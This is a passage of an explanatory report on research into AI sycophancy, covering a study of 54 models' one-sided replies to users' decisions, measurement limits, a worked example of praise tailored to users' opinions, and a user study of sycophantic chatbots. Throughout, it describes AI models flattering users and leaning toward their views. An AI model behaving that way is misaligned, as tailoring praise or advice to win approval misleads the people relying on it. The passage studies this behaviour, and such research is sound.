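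Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no clear increase in sycophancy among newer models. They sent 54 models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user described a decision and which way they were leaning. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the considerations in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Separate ratings of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

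This is far from proof that flattery has stopped growing. The judge found no considerations on either side in 24.4% of cases, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which could hide some differences between models. They also looked only at first replies, so they would miss a model that gives in later in a conversation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours, and mostly test models through programming interfaces rather than the apps people use.

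The two findings can both be true. Suppose an old model praises 60% of essays, whether or not the user likes them. A newer one praises 90% of the essays the user likes and 30% of those the user dislikes. If users like half of the essays, both models praise 60% overall, but only the newer model's praise depends on the user's opinion.

Flattery has not risen broadly, which is some evidence against the idea that models are being trained ever harder to win approval, whether from paid raters, users or AI judges. Paid raters may still encourage flattery, because developers now train against it, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and this could have offset the raters' effect. Praise tailored to the user has risen, which points more towards user feedback or AI judges, since both seem likely to reward flattery more than paid raters do.

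People may also reward flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make decisions, some of them after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. If approval peaks near the current level of flattery, training harder on approval would keep flattery about where it is. But these differences are tiny, and the decisions were about things like investments and forecasts. People who want support in a personal crisis might respond differently.

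Neither study shows that more flattery would lead to more factual errors. The ordinary chatbot tended to favour what participants already thought, yet on tasks with a correct answer, those who talked to it made smaller errors than those who had no chatbot.
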